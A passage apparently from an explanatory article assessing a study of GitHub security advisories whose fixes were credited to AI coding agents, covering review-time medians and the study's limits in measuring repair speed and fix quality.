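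GitHub did not review the advisories any faster. Those that came from a project's own page waited a median of 7.4 days, compared with 6.0 days for other advisories from the same months and 5.3 days for others published in the same week. There is little reason to expect a faster review, since an agent's part in the fix ended before the advisory joined the queue.

The study therefore cannot show whether agents speed up repairs. It measures time from when the advisory becomes public, so its data would not include the 13 days that the maintainer needed in the invented case at the beginning. Projects would have to publish the dates of their private reports before anyone could compare repairs made with and without an agent.

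The researchers also did not test the fixes. A credit does not show how much of the code an agent wrote or whether a person rewrote it, and the cited change may be a test or a copy of the fix applied to an older version. To judge the fixes' quality, someone would have to run the original attack and the project's ordinary tests against each repaired version, as Ma and colleagues did with their automated patches.
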